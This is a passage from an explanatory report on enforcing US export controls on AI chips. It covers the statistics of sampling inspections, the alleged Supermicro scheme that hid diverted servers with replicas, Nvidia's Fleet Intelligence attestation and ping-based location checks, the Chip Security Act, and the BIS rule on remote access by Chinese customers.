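So the replicas cut the inspector's chance of success from 96 per cent to about 25 per cent. That is no better than looking for gaps at a site where only one server in fifty is missing. To get back to 96 per cent with the same poor test, the inspector would have to check about 155 servers instead of 14. A better test achieves nearly as much without the extra checks:

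| Situation | Chance that one check exposes it | Chance that 14 checks expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth missing, no replicas | 20% | 96% |
| A fifth missing, inspector spots one replica in ten | 2% | 25% |
| A fifth missing, inspector spots nine replicas in ten | 18% | 94% |
| All missing, inspector spots one replica in ten | 10% | 77% |

Even the 25 per cent is probably too high. The calculation treats every replica as a separate chance to spot a fake, but replicas from one source will look much alike, so an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the others. In the worst case, there is a one in ten chance that the inspector can tell replicas from genuine servers. The chance of success then stays below 10 per cent however many machines the inspector looks at.

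### Testing the machine

A useful inspection has to establish that each server works and that it is the one the seller delivered. An older, cheaper server would pass if inspectors checked only that it worked, and a replica might pass if they only compared its label with a list. Inspectors can check both by running a known job on the server and reading the chips' identity from the chips themselves, not from the case.

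Inspectors can also easily check whether servers are real by reading the electricity meter, because 64 busy servers use several hundred kilowatts and replicas use none. This doesn't work for servers in storage, but inspectors then have reason to ask why they aren't in use. AI servers lose value quickly, so few honest buyers would leave many of them in a warehouse for long.

For an honest operator, the cost of a test depends on what the servers are doing. Assume each chip earns $3 an hour. Taking 14 eight-chip servers out of use for an hour costs 14 × 8 × $3 = $336, which is probably less than the inspector's airfare. But if one training job is running on all 64 servers and has to stop, the cost is 64 × 8 × $3 = $1,536 an hour, plus any work the customer loses. The operator also has to keep its customers' data from the inspector, for example by clearing a machine before the test.

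Operators will want notice of a visit, but notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. A reasonable compromise is for inspectors to agree on the date in advance but wait until they arrive to name the servers they will check.

Checking every server avoids sampling errors, although a poor test can still miss replicas. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), Megaspeed, the Singapore company under police investigation, has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance practices. The value of that census will depend on whether the firm tests the machines and whether it compares them with the sellers' delivery records or Megaspeed's own.

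### The Supermicro case

The best-documented failure of site inspections comes from a case US prosecutors brought in March 2026 against three people associated with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges. The account below is the prosecutors'.

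According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a South-East Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1 and on to China, though nobody involved had a licence to send them there.

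Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though press reports often give this figure as the value of the hardware diverted. The Justice Department gives a separate figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, which would be before the purchases the Justice Department counts. The restricted chips were Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200.

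Orders of this size should have been easy to question. If each server cost $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 of them. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need about 50 megawatts before cooling, five times the level at which BIS advises extra scrutiny of a data centre. A company with that much power available would be well known to the local electricity supplier.

Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang then tried to remove the holds and undermine the audits. Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

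In August 2025, Supermicro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say that the defendants had filled it with non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly used thousands of replicas over the whole scheme.

On one occasion, the auditor didn't even see the replicas in person. Scannell reported for CNN, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, that Sun sent photographs and videos to a compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. A larger sample would have made no difference to that audit, because the people under suspicion supplied all the evidence.

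Some of the same replicas were in a warehouse again when the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification in December 2025. AsiaOne reports that the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. It is unclear whether the officer believed him. The Justice Department describes only an "attempt" to pass the inspection and has surveillance pictures of the preparations, but Supermicro's chief executive has written that the scheme deceived federal authorities. The charges followed about three months later.

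### What the insiders could do

If the allegations are true, several checks failed. The end-user papers were false, and people inside Supermicro had helped to prepare them. The leases were also false, though a call to the landlord might have exposed them. The audit failed because the auditor was not independent and a replica could pass as a server.

The shipment holds are the most telling example because they worked at first. The compliance team saw that Company-1 was buying too much and stopped its shipments, but evidently lacked the power to keep them stopped when a co-founder wanted them sent. An insider could go around the compliance staff, whom an outside smuggler would have had to satisfy. Insiders also tend to know what the auditors will ask and when they will come.

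Better tests would only partly help. Inspectors who switched the machines on would probably have discovered the replicas, but a friendly auditor could have skipped the test. The seller also has to prevent its sales staff and the customer from choosing the auditor, and allow only the compliance department to lift a hold. Reporting the results to the board may not be enough. Liaw sat on Supermicro's board, so he would have received a report sent to all the directors, but not one sent only to a committee of independent directors.

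BIS recommends independent auditors as an alternative to the seller's own visits. These auditors do not report to the seller's managers, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please whoever pays it.

### Pleas and the company's reply

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The Justice Department had not listed the obstruction charge in March. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The plea makes the account of the scheme much more credible, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

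Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count. The Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive when it announced the charges, and he had not appeared in court by October.

Supermicro is not a defendant. On the day of the arrests, it said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its contract with Sun, and later cut ties with all three. Days later, Supermicro (2026) published a letter in which chief executive Charles Liang called the company a victim of "elaborate schemes" that had deceived its compliance team.

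Two independent directors then led an investigation, with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners. In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that the directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. The board adopted all the directors' recommendations for improving export compliance.

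These findings could both be correct even if everything in the indictment is true. "Current" management excludes Liaw, who had left by then. The directors also found that Supermicro had not "directly" sold controlled products to known restricted parties or places, but prosecutors allege sales through an intermediary. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here" in Gerut (2026), *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

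In an earlier review in 2024, after Supermicro's auditor EY resigned, a board member led an investigation of 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already under way by then, according to the dates in the court records.

Eleven transactions is a small sample. If 5 per cent of transactions were false, a random sample of 11 would include none of the false ones about 57 per cent of the time (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). Even if the reviewers picked one of Company-1's orders, its papers may have looked fine, since the defendants allegedly prepared them to satisfy this kind of review.

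Other investigations continue. In June 2026 Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has requested documents about customers. Gerut reports that the Taiwanese authorities detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July over sales to a technology company. Supermicro denied that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office and said it was cooperating, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). Liaw's trial has been moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer argued that the subpoena could produce documents relevant to his defence.

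## Can software show where a server is after it is sold?

Software on a server can report every day, not just on the day an inspector visits. Nvidia's tool for this is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it first offered to help customers keep their chips running well. Nvidia is making it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States so that they can verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

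Software can verify a chip's identity much more easily than its location. A chip can hold a secret key that a forger doesn't have, but nothing inside it records where it is. The service has to estimate the location from outside the chip or rely on what the customer enters.

### What the software reports

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's public description (2026), the agent monitors how busy the chips are, their power use, temperature, memory and errors, and the server's processor, disks and network. The agent sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees them on a dashboard.

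The direct burden on an honest operator is small. The service is free, and according to Nvidia's *Usage* manual, the agent needs under 500 megabytes of memory and 1 per cent of the processor. The agent can read a machine's settings but can't change them, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

The readings measure how hard a chip is working but don't identify who is using it. They look the same whether a chip is running at full load for a company in Shenzhen or a bank in Kuala Lumpur.

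The customer sees its own machines, and Nvidia holds the data because it runs the service. Nvidia's separate service for checking chip identity also collects IP addresses and each chip's unique identity, according to the privacy notice in that service's *Introduction*. BIS would see the records through audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said whether it will share data with BIS at other times.

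The data could also be gone by the time an auditor asks for it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years, so an operator would be wise to download its reports before the service deletes the underlying data.

### How a chip proves its identity

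Nvidia calls the identity check attestation. A technical post by Nvidia describes the steps:

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and its configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements, using certificates that trace back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware.
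5. Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or a fail.

The chip produces the signature with a private key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only that chip can produce it, so another machine can't pass the check by copying the serial number. The agent also contacts a server that supplies a nonce, a random number used only once. If the chip has to sign a new nonce each time, nobody can pass the check by resending an old answer. Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily or on demand.

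Attestation would be very useful against the replicas that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case, because a non-working replica can't sign anything. But in Fleet Intelligence, attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Of the chips in that case, only the B200 is new enough. The 64 H100 servers for Johor could appear on the dashboard, but their chips could not prove their identity through attestation.

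Without attestation, the inventory depends on what the machine reports about itself, which can be wrong even when no one has tampered with it. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation mention a bug, since fixed, that gave several GB200 chips the same serial number.

Attestation in Fleet Intelligence is also limited to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page. This mode protects a customer's data while the chip is working on it, so a neocloud that sells this protection may be unable to use attestation on the same servers.

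A pass means that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The same chip would also pass in Shenzhen.

### Where the location comes from

Nvidia's public guides do not appear to explain how Fleet Intelligence works out a machine's location, but press reports give the general idea. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says the feature does not use GPS, which would work badly inside a data centre. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the server and the delay in the server's communications. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, compares its accuracy to that of ordinary services that guess a computer's location from its IP address.

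The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones" that the customer chooses, such as a data centre, a state or a country. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the operator gives the agent the zone when enrolling a machine, and the service displays whatever the agent sends. A zone called "Johor" is therefore the customer's own claim about where the machine is, much like the installation address on an end-use statement.

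The release notes list a location for each machine and one for its compute zone. An auditor would need to know whether Nvidia measured each location or the customer supplied it. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature proves that the report came from Nvidia and that the customer has not edited it, but it does not prove that every entry is true.

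### Measuring distance by delay

The most promising way to check a chip's location is to time a message to it. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a request and measures how long the answer takes. Researchers call this ping-based verification.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

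greatest distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 1 millisecond, it is within about 100 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would need at least:

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 ms

A real answer would take longer because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. The closest large city in mainland China, Sanya on the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. An answer in much less than 20 milliseconds therefore rules out the mainland's cities.

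| Round trip to a landmark in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Johor? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Yes | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Yes | Only over a perfectly straight cable |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes | Yes |

A fast answer proves that the chip is near, because a message from Shenzhen cannot travel faster than light. Congestion can easily delay a message from Johor by 40 milliseconds, so a slow answer proves very little. The landmark should therefore measure several times and use the fastest result. Someone hiding a chip can add delay, but this only makes the chip look farther away than it is.

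The check works best with a landmark near each permitted site. If the nearest landmark is in another country, the fastest reply from a server at the permitted site might take 30 milliseconds, and a server anywhere in a large part of Asia could reply in that time.

The timing must also be tied to the chip's identity, because otherwise it shows only that some computer nearby answered. The chip can prove its identity by signing the landmark's random number, but signing takes time. If it takes 5 milliseconds and the landmark cannot separate this from the travel time, the greatest possible distance grows by 500 kilometres, though the test can still tell Johor from Shenzhen.

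The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the check's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is too imprecise to tell one building from another. At that scale, a timing error of a third of a millisecond can shift the result by as much as the distance being measured. Johor Bahru is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so the check could miss a server that crossed the border.

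It would also miss a transfer to a new owner who leaves the servers where they are. And customers in China can use all of a chip's computing power remotely, without the chip ever moving.

Voltgrid also reports a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. This is a bigger risk for estimates based on IP addresses or the customer's own entries than for a signed answer that arrives within a millisecond, because the speed of light limits how far away the sender can be. Nvidia has not disclosed how much Fleet Intelligence relies on each of these methods.

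### Machines that don't answer

A server that is switched off or disconnected from the internet sends nothing. The agent reports only while it is enrolled and running, and the customer controls both. A smuggler is unlikely to keep the agent running in China.

An inspector can still learn something when a server stops reporting. The service records when each machine last reported, and a newer chart shows the percentage of machines online over the past ten days. If 60 of the Kuala Lumpur company's 64 servers report every day and four have not reported since March, the inspector knows which four to ask about.

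But servers in legitimate use also stop reporting, because of repairs, network faults or a move to another hall. The 100,000 chips that Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. If 2 per cent of these were offline on a given day, Nvidia would have to find out why 250 servers had stopped reporting. It would have to limit how long a server can be offline, to 30 days for example, before the operator must account for it or show it to an inspector.

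Operators can also have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for a long time. Nvidia leaves this feature off by default. It logs each removal and keeps the removed machines in inventory reports, so an auditor can still find them.

A server that the customer never enrolled is harder to notice because it doesn't appear on the dashboard. To find it, someone has to compare the dashboard with the seller's delivery records. The Johor order contains 64 servers with 8 chips each, or 512 chips in total. If the dashboard shows 448 chips, 64 are missing, which is eight servers. Nvidia may not have the server maker's full delivery records, and the server maker may not have access to the dashboard, so they would have to share information to make this comparison.

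In the Supermicro case, if every server had been required to check in regularly, missed check-ins might have revealed the problem months before anyone visited the warehouse. But someone at the seller would still have had to act on them.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers within about a year of announcing it. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence around the same time and described it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed". The announcement was about power use, overheating and failing parts, and did not mention smuggling.

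In October 2026, Nvidia was still reluctant to link the software to smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked whether the software could prevent it, the company did not answer directly, saying instead that diversion was insignificant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Tom's Hardware then reported the condition for partner status in South-East Asia on 6 November. The requirement for all non-US neoclouds followed on 30 November, under the heading "Technology to Combat Smuggling and Diversion".

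Bloomberg described the wider set of measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia announced the measures the day before several days of congressional hearings began.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses, though Nvidia could stop supplying it with new chips. If the requirement applies only to new purchases, it will miss most of the servers that neoclouds already own.

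The 100,000 chips under monitoring are a very small part of the total. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped about 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure is about 3 million chips as most customers count them. On that basis:

100,000 ÷ 7,000,000 ≈ 1.4 per cent

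The true share is probably now below 1 per cent, since this estimate leaves out more than a year of sales. However, many of the other chips belong to large American cloud companies, which the new requirement doesn't cover. Nvidia has not published the share of chips at non-US neoclouds, which would be a more useful figure. For comparison, the estimated 5,000 servers in the Supermicro case would contain about 40,000 chips.

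Resellers seem willing to accept the tool. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at the American reseller International Computer Concepts, said his company would gladly adopt it if that helped its customers in Malaysia get approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He worried more about the new rules as a whole, because they added another layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed screening and could end up "vilifying an entire region".

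### The argument about back doors

A back door is a hidden way into a computer or chip that bypasses its normal security. A kill switch lets someone shut a device down remotely. Either could give an outsider power over a customer's machines. A location check is meant only to show where the machines are, but a badly designed one could also create a way in.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It published no technical evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that there was one.

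Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objection the following month, arguing that a built-in control is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He contrasted such controls with optional software that the user controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

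Fleet Intelligence mostly fits Reber's description of acceptable software. It is separate from the chip, its agent is open to inspection, and it can't change anything on the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that if Nvidia found smuggled chips in China this way, it could not switch them off but could probably use the data to trace how they got there.

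The software is no longer optional for some neoclouds. Even a customer that trusts the code may dislike giving an American company a daily record of its data centres, which American officials can audit. China's complaint is self-interested, since China opposes the export controls that the tracking would help enforce, but a cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil could reasonably share the concern.

A customer can trust software that it installs, reads and can remove, but for the same reasons a seller can't rely on that software if the customer is dishonest. Building the check into the firmware would make it harder to remove, but the customer would have to trust Nvidia more. Requiring regular signed answers is a reasonable compromise, because the customer keeps control of the machine and the seller has a reason to visit if the answers stop for a long time.

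### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) considered that August would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification. A covered chip would need one before any export, reexport or in-country transfer, so a neocloud abroad that resold old servers might also have to comply. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill.

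The mechanism need not be software. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted four kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certification by an American-headquartered company that it still has secure control of the chips
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Commerce Department approves

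Under this draft, an American cloud company in Johor could vouch for its own chips, while a Malaysian competitor there would need inspections or software. November 2026 coverage of the bill still described a choice among inspections, companies' own attestations and ping-based signals.

Supporters argue that location checks would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without the checks BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more approvals, which lead to more smuggling. CSET concluded in September that ping-based checks would be the most cost-effective option. They are also the hardest to get around, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Bot Mutiny.

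Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. They acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which cited NBC.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia and its rival AMD, opposes the bill and worries that it would hurt exports. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It is harder to argue that tracking is infeasible now that Nvidia requires a form of it from its own customers. "Untested" is a fairer criticism,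 since nobody outside Nvidia has published a test of how well Fleet Intelligence locates a chip that someone is trying to hide.

Supporters of the bill cite its text in response to concerns about back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The group describes the clause as a ban on such mechanisms, but the quoted words only prevent the law from requiring them.

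The back-door objection will become stronger if Congress requires advanced chips to have a valid licence to operate before they can connect. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would do this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Unlike a location check, this requirement would allow whoever controls the licences to stop a customer's chips from working, deliberately or by mistake, and anyone who stole the licensing keys could do the same.

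The Chip Security Act has wide support. According to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the text includes the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to hold final votes, which Bloomberg expected within days, and the president would then have to sign the bill.

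## What if the buyer keeps the servers and rents them out?

A neocloud can install its servers where it promised, never resell one, and still rent all their computing power to a Chinese company. The customer connects over the internet, uploads its data and programs, runs its job and downloads the results. This is called remote access, and it is how cloud companies serve all their customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim said that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used without having them at home because "you can dial in remotely".

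### How an honest buyer can pass every check

Suppose the Kuala Lumpur company rents all 64 of its servers to an AI company in Shenzhen, which could not have bought them without a US licence. Until November 2026, the Kuala Lumpur company could have done this openly and still passed almost every check that sellers commonly make.

The buyer's owners are Malaysian, so a seller that traced its ownership would find no Chinese parent. The buyer could truthfully write in its end-use statement that it rents out computing power, and a form like xByte's has no question about who the customers are. The site in Johor has enough power and cooling. The buyer has resold nothing, so it has kept to any no-resale condition. An inspector who visited a year later would find 64 working servers, and location software would show them in Johor. All these checks concern the servers' owner or location, and the Shenzhen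 company neither owns the servers nor works at the site.

A seller could have asked for the names of the neocloud's customers. BIS suggested something similar in May 2025, but only as good practice.

The law also allowed the rental. The Japanese firm Timewell explains that under the EAR, an export requires an item to move, or someone to disclose technology or source code. Running a calculation for a customer involves neither. By BIS's reasoning in 2009, a cloud company did not have to ask its customers' nationality. The main exception concerned weapons and military intelligence. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew its chips would train AI models for those purposes.

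Some members of Congress wanted to change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let BIS control remote access as a separate category from exports. According to Timewell, the House had passed the bill twice, and it had stalled in the Senate both times.

### Nvidia's 51 per cent demand

Nvidia set its own limit on cloud providers' Chinese business before the government did. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams gave the instruction verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). When the news agency AFP asked Nvidia about the demand, the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

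The demand applies to Nvidia's customers worldwide, not only in Asia, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026). It covers future contracts but not existing rental agreements, so a neocloud that signed a five-year lease with a Chinese company in September could keep it.

It is less clear whether the 51 per cent is a share of revenue or of GPU capacity. Most summaries of the Financial Times report refer to "services", and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes a share of an operator's overall business. Udinmwen's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (2026) calls it a revenue threshold. But Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) describes a refusal to sell to companies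 that rent more than 50 per cent of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. "Services" and "business" fit revenue slightly better, but Nvidia has not published a definition.

The answer could decide whether a neocloud gets its next order. Suppose it has 1,000 eight-chip servers and rents 450 of them to Chinese companies at $5 per chip per hour. It rents the other 550 to everyone else at $3.50. Its hourly revenue is:

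- from Chinese customers: 450 × 8 × $5 = $18,000
- from other customers: 550 × 8 × $3.50 = $15,400

Chinese customers use 45 per cent of the capacity, which is within the limit, but provide about 54 per cent of the revenue, which exceeds it. They could plausibly pay more for the same capacity because advanced chips are so scarce in China. Sputnik, citing the Financial Times, reported that a B300 system that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere in October cost about $2.8 million in China.

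Idle servers raise a similar problem. If the same neocloud rents 450 servers to Chinese companies and 300 to others, and leaves 250 idle, the Chinese companies have 45 per cent of its total capacity but 60 per cent of the capacity in use.

The reports also don't explain who counts as Chinese, so it is unclear whether a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company would. An operator that was only told the limit verbally has no text to consult, and it can't show that it complied if Nvidia's regional team later interprets the limit differently.

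### What the government's rule requires

BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS takes public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Companies will still have to take their questions and licence applications to BIS.

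The rule controls the servers and does not declare that renting out computing power is an export. A seller now needs a licence to ship servers if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. "Knows" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR.

The rule also covers servers that are already installed. If a data centre begins to supply that much computing power to Chinese companies a year after delivery, the change of use can count as an in-country transfer, even though nothing has moved. BIS requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to an owner who bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original sale. An owner also cannot avoid the rule by building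 the chips into a larger foreign-made system, because the EAR's exemption for some foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts does not apply here.

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP, the equivalent of just under 95 eight-chip H100 servers. A data centre can therefore supply up to 94 such servers to Chinese companies without this licence. Faster chips reach the limit with fewer servers. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 42 eight-chip B200 servers exceed it.

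Morrison Foerster's summary suggests that all of a data centre's Chinese customers count together. Two customers with 50 H100 servers each would then put the data centre over the limit. Several data centres also count as one if they are "linked", meaning their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

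The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. However, the same servers can also be used to train a language model. Fleet Intelligence does not record what a customer is using a chip for, so an official who wanted to check would depend mostly on the operator's records and what the customer said.

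BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese company can still rent more than 12 million TPP if the operator gets a licence. Data centres that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble getting more chips. Applying by the deadline is not enough, so an operator that applies in late January may have to cut off its customers while it waits.

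### The licence for five countries

The rule's other main requirement is a licence for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents the servers. Buyers with an American parent are exempt from only this requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor that supplied Chinese customers with the computing power of 200 H100 servers would apparently still need a licence under the remote access provision.

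The table shows how the two requirements combine for a new order. It assumes that the customers' work is not a recommender system.

| Data centre and its Chinese customers | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor, with no Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor, with 200 H100 servers rented to Chinese companies | Yes | Yes |
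| American-owned, in Johor, with no Chinese customers | No, but the seller reports the sale | No |
| American-owned, in Johor, with 200 H100 servers rented to Chinese companies | No, but the seller reports the sale | Yes |
| Japanese-owned, in Osaka, with no Chinese customers | No | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Osaka, with 200 H100 servers rented to Chinese companies | No | Yes |

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Unlike most of the sellers' checks, this gives a government such as Malaysia's a reason to watch its own data centres.

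Nvidia has publicly accepted the rule. It warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). At the end of November it said it would apply the remote access rules worldwide, and it urged Congress to write them into law, Martin reported. A statute would make the rules harder for a later administration to withdraw. It would also help defend them if a cloud company argued in court that BIS's power over exports does not extend to rentals.

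### A percentage and a fixed limit

Nvidia's demand and the BIS rule both restrict rentals to Chinese companies, but they affect different data centres. A percentage allows more Chinese business as a data centre grows, while a fixed limit does not. If Nvidia's 49 per cent is a share of capacity, a data centre with 5,000 eight-chip H100 servers could rent out this much to Chinese companies:

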